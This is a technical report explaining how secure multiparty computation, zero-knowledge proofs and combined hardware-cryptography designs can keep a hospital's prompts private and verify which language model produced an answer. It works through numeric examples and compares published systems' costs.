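In secure multiparty computation (MPC), the hospital splits its prompt into random pieces and sends them to servers that different organisations run. The servers compute the model's answer together, and no server learns anything from its own piece. Anyone who collects enough pieces can reassemble the prompt, so its secrecy depends on the organisations not combining them. MPC is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but the servers must exchange large amounts of data.

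### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose the hospital wants servers A and B to work with the number x = 7, and arithmetic again wraps around at 1,000. The hospital picks a random number, 412, and sends it to A. It sends B the difference, 7 − 412 = −405, which wraps around to 595. The two numbers are called shares of x. Server A cannot work out x from 412, because every possible x matches exactly one value of B's share. More computing power would not help, so the secrecy of this step does not depend on a hard problem that someone might solve in 2036.

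If the hospital splits y = 5 into 830 and 175, the servers can add x and y without exchanging messages. A computes 412 + 830, which wraps around to 242, and B computes 595 + 175 = 770. These add up to 1,012, which wraps around to 12. The servers can also multiply x by a number they both know, such as a public weight of 4. Each multiplies its own share by 4, giving 648 and 380 after wrapping around. These add up to 1,028, which wraps around to 28.

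### Multiplying two shared numbers

The product xy is harder to compute, because it contains terms such as 412 × 175 that combine a share from A with one from B. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A dealer prepares the triple in advance, without knowing x or y, and splits each of its three numbers between the servers.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum |
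|---|---|---|---|
| x | 412 | 595 | 7 |
| y | 830 | 175 | 5 |
| a | 700 | 423 | 123 |
| b | 251 | 205 | 456 |
| c = ab | 931 | 157 | 88 |
| First number sent, share of x − a | 712 | 172 | 884 |
| Second number sent, share of y − b | 579 | 970 | 549 |
| Share of xy | 431 | 604 | 35 |

A sends 712 and 579 to B, and B sends 172 and 970 to A. Both servers now know d = x − a = 884 and e = y − b = 549, which reveal nothing about x and y while a and b stay secret. Because x = d + a and y = e + b,

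xy = de + db + ea + c.

Each server puts its own shares of a, b and c into this formula, and only A adds the term de. A gets 431 and B gets 604, which add up to 35 modulo 1000.

Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. If two secrets had the same mask, the difference between the opened numbers would equal the difference between the secrets, as *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out. The dealer must also not collude with either server. If A told the dealer that d = 884, the dealer could add a = 123 and recover x = 7. A two-server system with a dealer therefore has three parties that must not collude.

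### Why softmax needs so many messages

A language model's linear layers multiply matrices, and the servers can mask a whole matrix at once. Multiplying 128 tokens by a weight matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 takes 2.1 billion multiplications, but the servers open only 17.3 million masked numbers, all in one exchange. If the weights are public, the servers need no exchange for this step.

The servers still have to rescale the result, as in CKKS. In many earlier systems, each server rescaled its own share. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have since found this shortcut insecure, and uses a secure protocol instead, which adds overhead.

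Softmax and the activation functions are harder because they need comparisons. The sign of a shared number depends on the sum of both shares, which neither server may learn. Softmax implementations usually start by finding the largest score to keep the exponentials small. For 128 scores, this takes seven stages of pairwise comparisons, which must run one after another.

The exponentials come next. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, approximate them with

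exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/32)³²,

which takes five squarings in a row. For x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. PUMA replaces the exponential with zero when x is below −14, and it treats the activation function GeLU in a similar way, using a polynomial only between −4 and 3. An unusual medical record therefore can't push a value outside the polynomial's interval unnoticed, as it could under homomorphic encryption.

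Sigma and FuseFSS reduce the number of messages with function secret sharing. The servers open a masked value x̂ = x + r, where r is random. For each comparison or table lookup g, the dealer has prepared two keys that define functions g₀ and g₁ with

g₀(x̂) + g₁(x̂) = g(x̂ − r).

Neither key alone reveals r. Each server applies its own key to x̂ and gets a share of the answer without sending anything. Sigma generates the keys with the AES cipher, so secrecy again depends on a computational assumption, but a different one from ring-LWE.

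The drawback is the size of the keys. When Llama2-7B processes 128 tokens, it evaluates its activation function about 45 million times. In the version of Sigma for ordinary processors, each evaluation needs a 1.46-kilobyte key, so this function alone requires about 66 gigabytes of keys.

Some messages remain, and the servers spend time waiting for them. Ma and colleagues estimate the total time as

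T = T_comp + 2D/W + R × t,

where T_comp is computing time, D is the data each server sends, W is the bandwidth, R is the number of rounds of messages, and t is the time for a round trip. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, they measured 1.15 seconds on their own equipment. They project 3.36 seconds on a local network and 9.94 seconds on a wide-area network with a round trip of 4 milliseconds. The projections imply about 1,100 rounds, or more than 90 for each of the model's 12 layers. If the servers were far enough apart for a round trip of 40 milliseconds, they would spend about 45 seconds just waiting.

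### How many parties may be corrupt

MPC protocols differ in how many corrupt parties they tolerate and in what those parties may do. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for three servers, classifies the earlier systems for language models. The table adds the strictest version, in which each party needs to trust only itself.

| Setting | Secrecy fails if | Language-model systems | Main cost |
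|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, honest-but-curious | Both pool their shares | BOLT, BumbleBee | Heavy cryptography between the servers |
| Two servers and a dealer, honest-but-curious | Any two of the three pool what they know | Sigma, FuseFSS | Very large keys |
| Three servers, one honest-but-curious | Any two pool their shares | PUMA, Ditto | A third server |
| Three servers, one malicious | Any two collude | Privformer, Mosformer | Extra computation to catch cheating |
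| Any number of parties, all but one malicious | No honest party is left | None in Cheng and colleagues' survey | The highest overhead |

With three servers, the hospital does not need a dealer. In PUMA, the hospital splits x into three shares and gives each server a different pair, so any two servers together hold all three shares. Because the shares overlap, each server can compute its part of a product alone and then send one masked number to a neighbour.

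A third party makes the computation easier but adds ways for it to fail. If each party is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that two particular servers collude is p², and the probability that at least two of three collude is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1%, these are 0.01% and about 0.03%. Adding parties reduces the risk only if more of them have to collude to break the system, and then the computation slows down. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

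Protocols for larger groups exist, but researchers have tested them on other kinds of model. In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran image-recognition networks on up to 63 servers. Their protocol reduces communication by packing k numbers into one sharing, but this lowers the number of corrupt servers it can tolerate by k − 1. With 11 servers and k = 2, it tolerates four corrupt servers instead of five.

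The honest-but-curious protocols do not prevent a server from falsifying the result. If B adds 1 to its share of xy, the hospital gets 36 instead of 35 and cannot tell. Protocols for malicious parties detect such changes. According to Cheng and colleagues, Privformer, which has this protection, is about five times slower than the honest-but-curious Ditto on a basic transformer. Mosformer is 3.4 to 5.3 times faster than Privformer and another earlier protocol for malicious parties, so most of that gap may have closed. However, this comparison covers the online phase and leaves out key generation, and the largest models tested were versions of BERT and GPT-2. Cheng and colleagues consider two-party malicious security for transformers an open problem. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a 2025 system that works towards it with function secret sharing.

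### From five minutes per token to ten seconds per prompt

PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter language model under MPC, in 2023. PUMA reports a time of around five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, though its detailed measurements were somewhat faster. With an eight-token prompt, the first token took 200 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes of communication, and a second token took another 164 seconds. The three servers had no GPUs.

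Sigma moved the work to GPUs a year later. With one GPU per server and a fast local network, it ran Llama2-7B on 128 tokens in 23 seconds, and the servers exchanged 12 gigabytes. The model's accuracy on a word-prediction test was 69.92% under Sigma, compared with 70.17% for the ordinary model. FuseFSS, published in June 2026, replaces Sigma's hand-written protocols for functions like softmax with automatically generated ones. Ma and colleagues ran both systems on the same pair of newer GPUs.

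| Model | Tokens | Online time, Sigma / FuseFSS | Communication, Sigma / FuseFSS | Keys, Sigma / FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.61 / 1.15 s | 1.06 / 0.89 GB | 18 / 14 GB |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.42 / 1.07 s | 0.89 / 0.78 GB | 15 / 12 GB |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 128 | 6.33 / 5.12 s | 4.33 / 3.92 GB | 82 / 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.9 / 8.9 s | Not reported | 146 / 134 GB |
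| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.5 / 10.6 s | Not reported | 175 / 160 GB |

The online time excludes the keys, which the dealer can prepare before the prompt arrives. Generating them for Llama-3.1-8B takes 6.6 seconds, but sending the 160 gigabytes of keys at one gigabyte per second takes 160 seconds, about 15 times as long as the computation itself. Every request needs new keys, so key delivery would limit a busy service more than its GPUs would.

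The servers also had an unusually fast connection. In the BERT-base test, they exchanged 0.89 gigabytes in 0.13 seconds, or about 7 gigabytes per second. The hospital wants different organisations to run the servers, and two organisations in different places would rarely have such a link.

The figures for the hospital's 8,000-token record have to be extrapolated. On Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the input from 32 to 64 tokens added 0.09 seconds and 1.6 gigabytes of keys per extra token. At that rate, the record would require about 12 minutes and 13 terabytes of keys. Scaling up Sigma's 12 gigabytes of communication gives about 750 gigabytes, which would take half an hour to send at 400 megabytes per second. These estimates are low, because the work for softmax grows with the square of the length, and they cover at most the first token of the summary. Even so, homomorphic encryption would need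 more than six hours for the same step.

Gupta and colleagues calculate that Sigma takes 73 times as long as an unprotected model, based on 27 seconds for Sigma and 0.37 seconds for ordinary software. The true slowdown is probably greater, because 0.37 seconds is slow for an unprotected model of this size. The Cerium paper, which describes a homomorphic system, reports 0.03 seconds for a similar unprotected model, though on a faster GPU.

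### Non-collusion as a claim about institutions

A single share provably reveals nothing, but no proof can ensure that the two organisations keep their shares apart. One server could send its shares to the other at any time without the hospital finding out, because the servers already exchange gigabytes for every prompt.

For two servers, the probability that an attacker gets both shares is

Pr[A and B] = Pr[A] × Pr[B | A],

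where A and B stand for the compromise of each server. MPC protects the prompt well if the second factor is small, meaning that breaking one server hardly helps with the other.

**Two servers with one owner.** Here the second factor is close to 1. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who rents machines from several cloud providers and puts one share on each. The developer administers all the machines, so a thief with the developer's password still gets every share. The paper finds a similar weakness in companies that guard cryptocurrency keys by splitting each key across several devices. A single company installs all the devices, and customers cannot check that it did so honestly. PUMA's three test servers were all in Alibaba's cloud, which is fine for measuring speed but would be a poor choice for real prompts.

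When two independent companies hold the shares, a court with authority over both can order each to hand over its own. The companies can obey without ever having dealt with each other, so the risk remains even though they may have good reasons not to collude, such as having to trust each other to keep the collusion secret. Choosing companies in different countries makes this harder, because the authorities then need the cooperation of two legal systems.

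Deleting the shares after every request also helps, because otherwise the promise not to collude has to hold for as long as the record is sensitive. A merger in 2036 could put both shares of a prompt from 2026 on the same disk. A court could still order the companies to keep future shares, but the added legal risk for a hospital is small if the same court could demand the record from the hospital directly.

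If two clouds run the same MPC software, an intruder who finds a flaw in it can use it against both companies, even if they do not collude. The risk of losing both shares therefore depends heavily on whether break-ins are independent. As an illustration, suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into a given server each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing both shares in the same year is 0.01%. If one in five successful attacks also works on the other server, the chance rises to 0.2%, which is 20 times as high.

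Dauterman and colleagues conclude that protection against shared flaws requires different implementations or formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Writing a second implementation of a system as complex as Sigma would be expensive, and both versions would still have to follow the same protocol exactly. The operating system, GPU drivers and software update channel can be shared weaknesses too. Organisations could also put each server in a TEE from a different chip maker.

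### Where side channels stop mattering

A major advantage of this separation over a TEE is that the designers don't need to foresee every possible leak. Popa explains in *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* that if a protocol tolerates a certain number of malicious parties, it doesn't matter how an attacker compromises their machines. An attacker who put an interposer on A's memory bus, exploited a microcode flaw or traced A's memory accesses would see 412 but would not learn that x = 7.

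MPC protects the prompt only while the number of corrupt parties stays within the permitted limit. As Popa notes, it does not protect the honest parties against side channels. If an attacker extracts B's shares as well, B counts as corrupt even though its owner did nothing wrong, and the prompt is exposed.

Popa's argument is also about protocols for malicious parties, and she sets aside the setup with two outsourced servers as weaker. PUMA, Sigma and FuseFSS assume honest-but-curious parties, so they tolerate an attack that only reads one server's memory, but their proofs don't cover one that changes what the server does. No system in the tables above runs a model of 7 billion parameters with malicious security.

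### Who would run the second server

A few services already involve a second organisation. Mozilla's Firefox browser collects usage statistics through two servers, one of which belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt. Dauterman and colleagues report that even this arrangement was hard to set up, because the organisations had to test and debug a joint system without a common release process. Meta at first needed months to add a new advertiser to an MPC system that measured the effect of advertisements.

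Those systems calculate simple statistics. For a language model, the second server would need its own GPUs and would take part in every step of every request. A non-profit could hardly run it for free, and if the model's owner pays, the hospital has to ask how independent the server's operator is.

The hospital could run the second server itself, as Gupta and colleagues intend for Sigma, so that it would not have to trust a second company not to collude. But Sigma's test machines each had a terabyte of memory and a GPU with 46 gigabytes, and a hospital with such a machine could run an 8-billion-parameter model without any cryptography. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) note in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that running a model locally gives strong privacy, because no data leaves the user's machine, but requires enough hardware and access to the weights. Running half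 of an MPC system therefore makes sense for the hospital only if the model's owner keeps the weights secret. The results for FuseFSS don't establish the overhead of MPC with secret weights, because Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise.

Keeping the weights secret also raises the problem of who runs the dealer. If the owner runs it, the owner can use the masks on the hospital's data to read the prompts. If the hospital runs it, the hospital can remove the masks from the weights. They need a third organisation that both trust, or a protocol in which the two servers generate the random numbers together. Sigma mentions such protocols but uses a dealer.

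An owner might accept this arrangement if it runs one server itself, because the hospital's server then sees only masked weights. Handing the weights to three outside servers, as PUMA allows, requires much more trust, because any two of them could reconstruct the model. The shares of a prompt are needed for only one request, but the shares of the weights have to stay available for as long as the service runs, and a single lapse in that time would be enough to expose the model.

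MPC also does not stop customers from learning about the model through its answers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered one layer of commercial OpenAI models for less than $20, whereas Gupta and colleagues had written in 2024 that such attacks were known only for very simple networks. Providers responded to the attack by restricting the features it used. MPC would make such attacks, and any other misuse, harder for the model's owner to notice, because the owner could no longer read the prompts. Ma and colleagues suggest limiting the number of requests per customer and checking the answers at points where the system reveals them, but a hospital that wants its summaries kept secret would not let the owner check them.

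The hospital can't introduce MPC on its own. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that every cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider needs the provider's cooperation. The model's owner would have to pay for the extra servers and give up access to the prompts, mainly for its customers' benefit.

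## Zero-knowledge proofs: showing that the right model ran

Homomorphic encryption and the MPC systems that can run large models hide the hospital's prompt, but neither shows that the answer came from the right model. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this, but they don't hide the prompt from the server, because the server runs the model on unencrypted numbers as usual. It then takes much longer to produce a proof that it ran the model correctly. Unlike an attestation, the proof does not depend on the server's chip.

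### What the proof states

Before the service starts, the provider publishes a commitment C to its weights. For a prompt x and an answer y, the proof then establishes that

the provider knows weights W such that Commit(W) = C and f(W, x) = y.

The hospital knows C, x and y. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for auditing trained models, requires such a proof to be sound, meaning that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. Checking the proof must also be much faster than repeating the computation, and the proof must hide the model's weights and intermediate results.

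The function f has to be deterministic. Language models often pick each token at random from several likely ones. A provider that could choose the random numbers could generate a hundred summaries with the right model and return the one it preferred, along with a valid proof. To prevent this, either the two sides have to fix the random numbers in advance or the model always has to take the most likely token.

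The term "zero-knowledge" can mislead a hospital into thinking that the server can't read its prompt. The proof hides the prover's information from whoever checks it, and here the prover is the server. To make the proof, the server needs all the intermediate results, which it gets by running the model on the readable prompt.

Suppose a server runs the committed model on a patient's record, returns the summary with a valid proof, and keeps a copy of the record to sell. The hospital's check correctly passes because f(W, x) = y is true. Copying x does not change that equation, so even a perfect proof system would not detect the theft.

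A proof can hide the prompt from third parties. In Wang's NanoZK system, an auditor can receive only a hash of the encoded prompt. A regulator could then confirm which model summarized a record without seeing the record itself. The hash hides the prompt only if the prompt is hard to guess, because an auditor who suspected one of a few short prompts could hash each of them and compare.

### Reducing a matrix product to one random point

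The provider first commits to the weights. It can hash them in small blocks, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one short value is left. That value would change if any weight changed. Most systems commit to a polynomial that passes through all the weights, so that the provider can later prove the polynomial's value at any point. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, which takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model with 400 billion parameters. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

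Next, the provider turns the model's arithmetic into equations between whole numbers. It scales decimals as CKKS does. All arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. Some steps are easier to check than to compute. To divide 30,750 by 100, the provider supplies the result 307 and the remainder 50, and the proof only has to show that 307 × 100 + 50 = 30,750 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99.

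Matrix products make up most of the work. Take the matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input x = (5, 6), and p = 101. The provider claims that Wx = (17, 39). Recomputing every entry would cost the hospital as much as running the layer, and it would need the weights. Instead, it draws a line through the two claimed entries:

Y(t) = 17 + 22t, so Y(0) = 17 and Y(1) = 39.

Blending the two rows of W in the same way gives (1 + 2t, 2 + 2t). If the claim is right, multiplying the blended row by x gives Y(t) at every t. The hospital picks t = 10 at random. Then Y(10) = 237, which wraps around to 35, and the blended row (21, 22) gives 21 × 5 + 22 × 6 = 237, also 35. Had the provider claimed (17, 40), the line would have given 247, or 45. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a false claim survives for at most one of the 101 possible values of t. (This step is closely related to Freivalds'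 check, a classical test for matrix products.)

The hospital doesn't know the blended row, however, so the provider still has to prove that its product with x is 35. It does this with a protocol called sumcheck:

1. The provider draws a line through the row's entries, R(s) = 21 + s, and one through the input's, X(s) = 5 + s. It sends their product, g(s) = s² + 26s + 105.
2. The hospital checks that g(0) + g(1) = 105 + 132 = 237, or 35.
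3. The hospital picks s = 7 at random and computes g(7) = 336, or 33. It knows the input, so it also computes X(7) = 12.
4. The provider states that R(7) = 28 and proves this against the commitment, because 28 is the value of the committed polynomial at the point (10, 7).
5. The hospital checks that 28 × 12 = 336, or 33.

Sumcheck has reduced a claim about the whole matrix to a claim about one value. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each line becomes a polynomial in 12 variables, because 2¹² = 4,096, and sumcheck takes 12 rounds instead of one. Zero-knowledge versions hide g(s) and the value 28 with random masks, because sending them openly would reveal a little about the weights each time. FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

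The checks on the layers have to be linked. zkLLMPoT works backwards from the result. The check on each layer reduces a claim about its output to a claim about its input, until the last claim is about the input text, which the verifier already has. NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs through hashes of the intermediate results, so several machines can work on the proof for one answer at the same time. Its proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes.

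### Lookup tables and hashed challenges

Exponentials and square roots do not fit into simple equations. NanoZK stores 65,536 values of the exponential function between −8 and 8 in a public table, and the provider proves that every pair of input and output it used occurs there. A common way to do this turns each pair into a single number fᵢ and each table entry into a number tⱼ, counts how often the provider used each entry (mⱼ), and checks at a random point z that

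Σᵢ 1/(z − fᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(z − tⱼ).

A pair missing from the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost every z.

Wang found that the tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001 in six combinations of models and texts. The tables are also safer than the polynomials that homomorphic encryption needs, because the server producing a zero-knowledge proof sees the numbers and can detect when one falls outside the table.

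So far the hospital has had to send random challenges and wait for replies. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes this exchange by having the provider compute each challenge itself, as a hash of everything it has already fixed:

t = H(C, x, y, earlier messages).

If the hash function behaves like a random one, the provider cannot predict t until it has fixed its claims. The proof becomes a file that anyone can check later. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which presents a provable language model called ZK-DeepSeek, uses this step to obtain proofs whose size stays constant regardless of the model's depth.

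Hashing also gives a dishonest provider more chances to cheat. A provider that guesses wrong is caught when the hospital sends the challenges, but one that computes them itself can privately try false claims until one passes. With p = 101, that would take only about a hundred attempts. Real systems therefore need a far smaller chance of accepting a false claim. NanoZK bounds this chance at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

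### How a false proof can pass

The hash must cover every public value. If a programmer forgets to include y, the provider knows t = 10 before it chooses an answer. It can then look for a false answer whose line also passes through 35 at t = 10, such as (18, 50), since 18 + 32 × 10 = 338, which wraps around to 35. All the later steps are the same as for the true answer, so the hospital accepts it.

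In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed this mistake in several widely used proof libraries, under the name Frozen Heart. The mathematics of those proof systems was sound, but the software let an attacker prove false statements.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that even a complete hash can fail. They attacked a standard type of proof built on sumcheck. For any program and any output, they could write an equivalent program and "prove" that it had produced that output. The attack works because the rewritten program evaluates the hash function as part of its own computation. A hospital should therefore not accept a model description that the provider wrote and nobody else inspected. A description that contains only the usual layers of a language model leaves much less room for this attack.

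The full guarantee is that a provider with feasible computing power, behaving in any way it likes, cannot pass off a wrong answer as the committed model's, provided that:

1. the underlying mathematical problems are hard;
2. the hash function is a good substitute for random challenges;
3. nobody kept the secret from the setup, if the system has one;
4. the equations describe the intended model, and C is the commitment to its weights;
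5. the hospital's verification software is correct.

NanoZK relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. FlashProve relies on the hash function BLAKE2, which should withstand one. A future break matters less for proofs than for encrypted prompts. If the hospital checks a proof in 2026, the provider cannot have forged it with a method discovered in 2036. But a regulator who first sees the proof in 2036 could rely on it only with evidence of when the provider made it. The weights may be at greater risk, because in some systems a later break could also remove the masks that hide them in old proofs.

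Some proof systems, typically those based on a technique called pairings, need a setup step in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy the number. Anyone who keeps it can forge proofs that every verifier accepts, much as a thief with a chip vendor's signing key can forge attestations. Several organisations can generate the parameters together, which keeps the setup secure as long as at least one of them is honest. NanoZK does not need a secret number.

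A commitment binds the provider to one set of weights, but it does not show whether they are the advertised ones. A provider that commits to a weaker model from the start can still truthfully prove that the committed model produced every answer. If the advertised weights are public, anyone can download them, recompute the commitment, and check that it matches the provider's. For a secret model, someone has to connect the commitment C to evidence about the model's quality.

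Liang and colleagues describe a method in which the provider commits to the weights before an auditor chooses test texts, so the provider cannot tune the model to them. The provider then proves the committed model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, at 512 tokens. These times are for separate operations, so a complete proof would take longer. The hospital could then compare the commitment from the audit with the one behind its own answers. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one in service.

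The model in the proof also differs slightly from the usual one because it uses whole numbers and tables. A provider that serves customers from faster, ordinary software may occasionally produce a different token from the one the model in the proof would produce, and then it cannot prove the answer it gave.

**Verification software.** FlashProve proves the soundness and zero knowledge of its protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which accepts only what the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one in C++, which agreed with the Lean verifier on every test. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and a person still has to check that the Lean statements express the right properties. The software that generates the zero-knowledge proofs is not formally verified. A mistake there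 cannot make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could expose the weights.

In a post on the Ethereum Foundation's website, Gunton examines another attempt at formal verification. Succinct Labs announced in October 2025 that it was working with Nethermind to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which proves that ordinary programs ran correctly. The work established strong security properties for some parts. Gunton also describes previously unknown gaps, which have since been disclosed to Succinct.

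### What the proofs cost

The systems prove different amounts of work, so their times are not directly comparable.

| System | Model and hardware | What the time covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Parts of one pass through the model | 620 s | 2.36 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, one H100 | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | About 21 s |
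| DeepProve | GPT-2 | All tokens, averaged | 0.34 s per token | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | All tokens, averaged | 0.70 s per token | 1–3.7 s |
| NanoZK | One layer of width 128, one processor without a GPU | One layer | 94.2 s | About 1.8 s |

The table's figures for zkLLM come from the 2024 paper that introduced the system, in which the proof was 183 kilobytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at around 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) notes that zkLLM covers only certain components, such as softmax.

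DeepProve's proof covers the whole answer. It saves work by checking the finished text instead of replaying its generation token by token. Once all the tokens exist, the model can process them together, as it does in prefill, and the proof only has to show that each token was the right choice given the ones before it. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

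NanoZK is the furthest from practical use on a large model. Wang ran complete layers only up to a width of 128, while GPT-2 small has a width of 768. The estimate of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 small assumes a GPU version that Wang has not tested.

FlashProve is the only one of these systems with results for a model as large as those that providers now sell, Llama 4 Maverick. The model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the amount of proving work depends on that smaller number. The GPU loads the weights one layer at a time from about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes.

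Reported speeds for FlashProve differ. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different way of checking a server's work, cites the 58.8 seconds in the table, or about 17 prompt tokens per second. Pogorelec gives 110 tokens per second on one H100. The higher figure may come from proving several requests together, so that they share the loading of the weights. At these speeds, a proof for the hospital's 8,000-token record would take roughly one to eight minutes. The hospital's model is smaller, which should shorten the time, but the work for softmax grows faster than the length of the record.

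A proof for the hospital's own type of model could take much longer with less specialised software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, cites a preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on one processor core. At that speed, proving a 128-token summary would take more than five hours. The preprint does not describe its test setup, so the figure is weak evidence.

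FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. That is close to the factor of 73 for Sigma, the two-server MPC system, and far below the thousands for homomorphic encryption. A delay also does less harm here, because the server can return the summary at once and send the proof a few minutes later, while an encrypted answer doesn't exist until the slow computation ends. A doctor could read the summary right away, and the hospital's software could raise an alarm if the proof failed or never arrived.

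The hospital can reduce the computation further by asking for proofs of only some answers. If it chooses 1% of them at random after the provider has returned them, a factor of 72 adds about 72% to the total GPU time. A provider that cheated on n answers would go undetected with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 answers and 5% for 300. The hospital could also request a proof for any summary that led to an important decision. The provider would have to keep the prompts until the hospital had chosen which answers to check, which makes the copying problem worse.

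### Checking a few paths instead of everything

Anchuri and colleagues take samples within a single computation. Their server commits to all the intermediate results of a request, called the trace. The client then picks a random number in the model's output and checks that it follows from the previous layer's results and the model's weights:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aᵢ are the results in the previous layer, wᵢⱼ are the weights that connect them to aⱼ, and φ is the activation function. The client picks one of the aᵢ at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the prompt. Checking scattered numbers instead would be less reliable, because traces of two different models tended to differ only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A full path also ties the answer to the prompt, which the server cannot change.

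This reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, because the server only has to hash its results and reveal a few of them. However, the client loses the guarantee that a server using any feasible strategy has only a negligible chance of passing off a wrong answer. The formal guarantee covers only a server that runs a different model whose behaviour differs substantially from the right one. The test detected every such substitution in the experiments. The guarantee doesn't cover a quantized copy that gives nearly the same answers, although this is one of the cheaper-to-run substitutes a customer might want to detect.

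A server could also run the right model and then forge a trace for a different answer. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, such as adjusting the trace by gradient descent or swapping scores in the output, and all failed. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried. The belief that learning with errors is hard also rests on failed attacks, but researchers have been attacking that problem since 2005.

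Each path reveals real weights, so the method is not zero-knowledge either. If a layer's matrix has 4,096 rows, each request would expose one random row, and a customer would see them all after about 36,000 requests on average. Stanford's ChatEHR had 23,000 sessions in its first three months. At one request per session, a hospital with similar usage could collect the whole matrix in about five months. This leak does not matter for a model whose weights anyone can download.

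## Designs that combine hardware and cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof leaves the hospital's prompt readable on the server. A TEE hides the prompt, but an attacker can defeat it with an interposer. Several research groups therefore combine hardware with cryptography. A combination is safer than either part alone only if an attacker has to defeat both.

### Chained and layered assumptions

Suppose that, over the years a record stays sensitive, there is a 5% chance that the chip's protection fails and a 2% chance that the cryptography fails. (The numbers are only an illustration.) In a chained design, the prompt stays secret only if both hold. The chance of exposure is then

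1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%,

which is worse than with either method alone. In a layered design, an attacker has to break both. If the two failures are independent, the chance is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

A design can also use each method for a different goal. For example, the provider could run the model in a TEE to keep the prompt secret and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the right model ran. The prompt then has a 5% chance of leaking, and the hospital has a 2% chance of receiving a forged answer. The chance that something goes wrong is still 6.9%, but an operator who breaks the chip can read the prompt without being able to pass off a cheaper model's answer.

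As with two MPC servers, the 0.1% figure depends heavily on the two layers failing independently. A shared software flaw or a corrupt technician with access to both layers could undermine that independence. If the program keeps its decryption keys inside the TEE, anyone who breaks the TEE also gets the keys, so the second layer adds no protection against that attack.

Andreoletti and colleagues expect providers to move from TEEs to designs that add cryptography and rely less on hardware, and eventually to fully homomorphic encryption. But many designs that combine hardware and cryptography are chained, because their main purpose is to let a small trusted part use cheap, untrusted GPUs.

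### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplication by fixed weights. A trusted part, such as a TEE or the hospital's own computer, can send these multiplications to an untrusted GPU and do the rest itself, including softmax and the choice of each token. It then needs a way to check the GPU's results and hide the inputs.

Freivalds' check solves the first problem for products of two matrices. Suppose the GPU receives the matrices A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that their product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The trusted part picks two random numbers, r = (3, 5), and uses them to blend the rows of A and of C:

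rA = (18, 26)
(rA)B = (272, 316)
rC = (272, 316).

The last two results agree, so the claim passes. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, rC would have been (272, 321), and the check would have failed. When the arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p.

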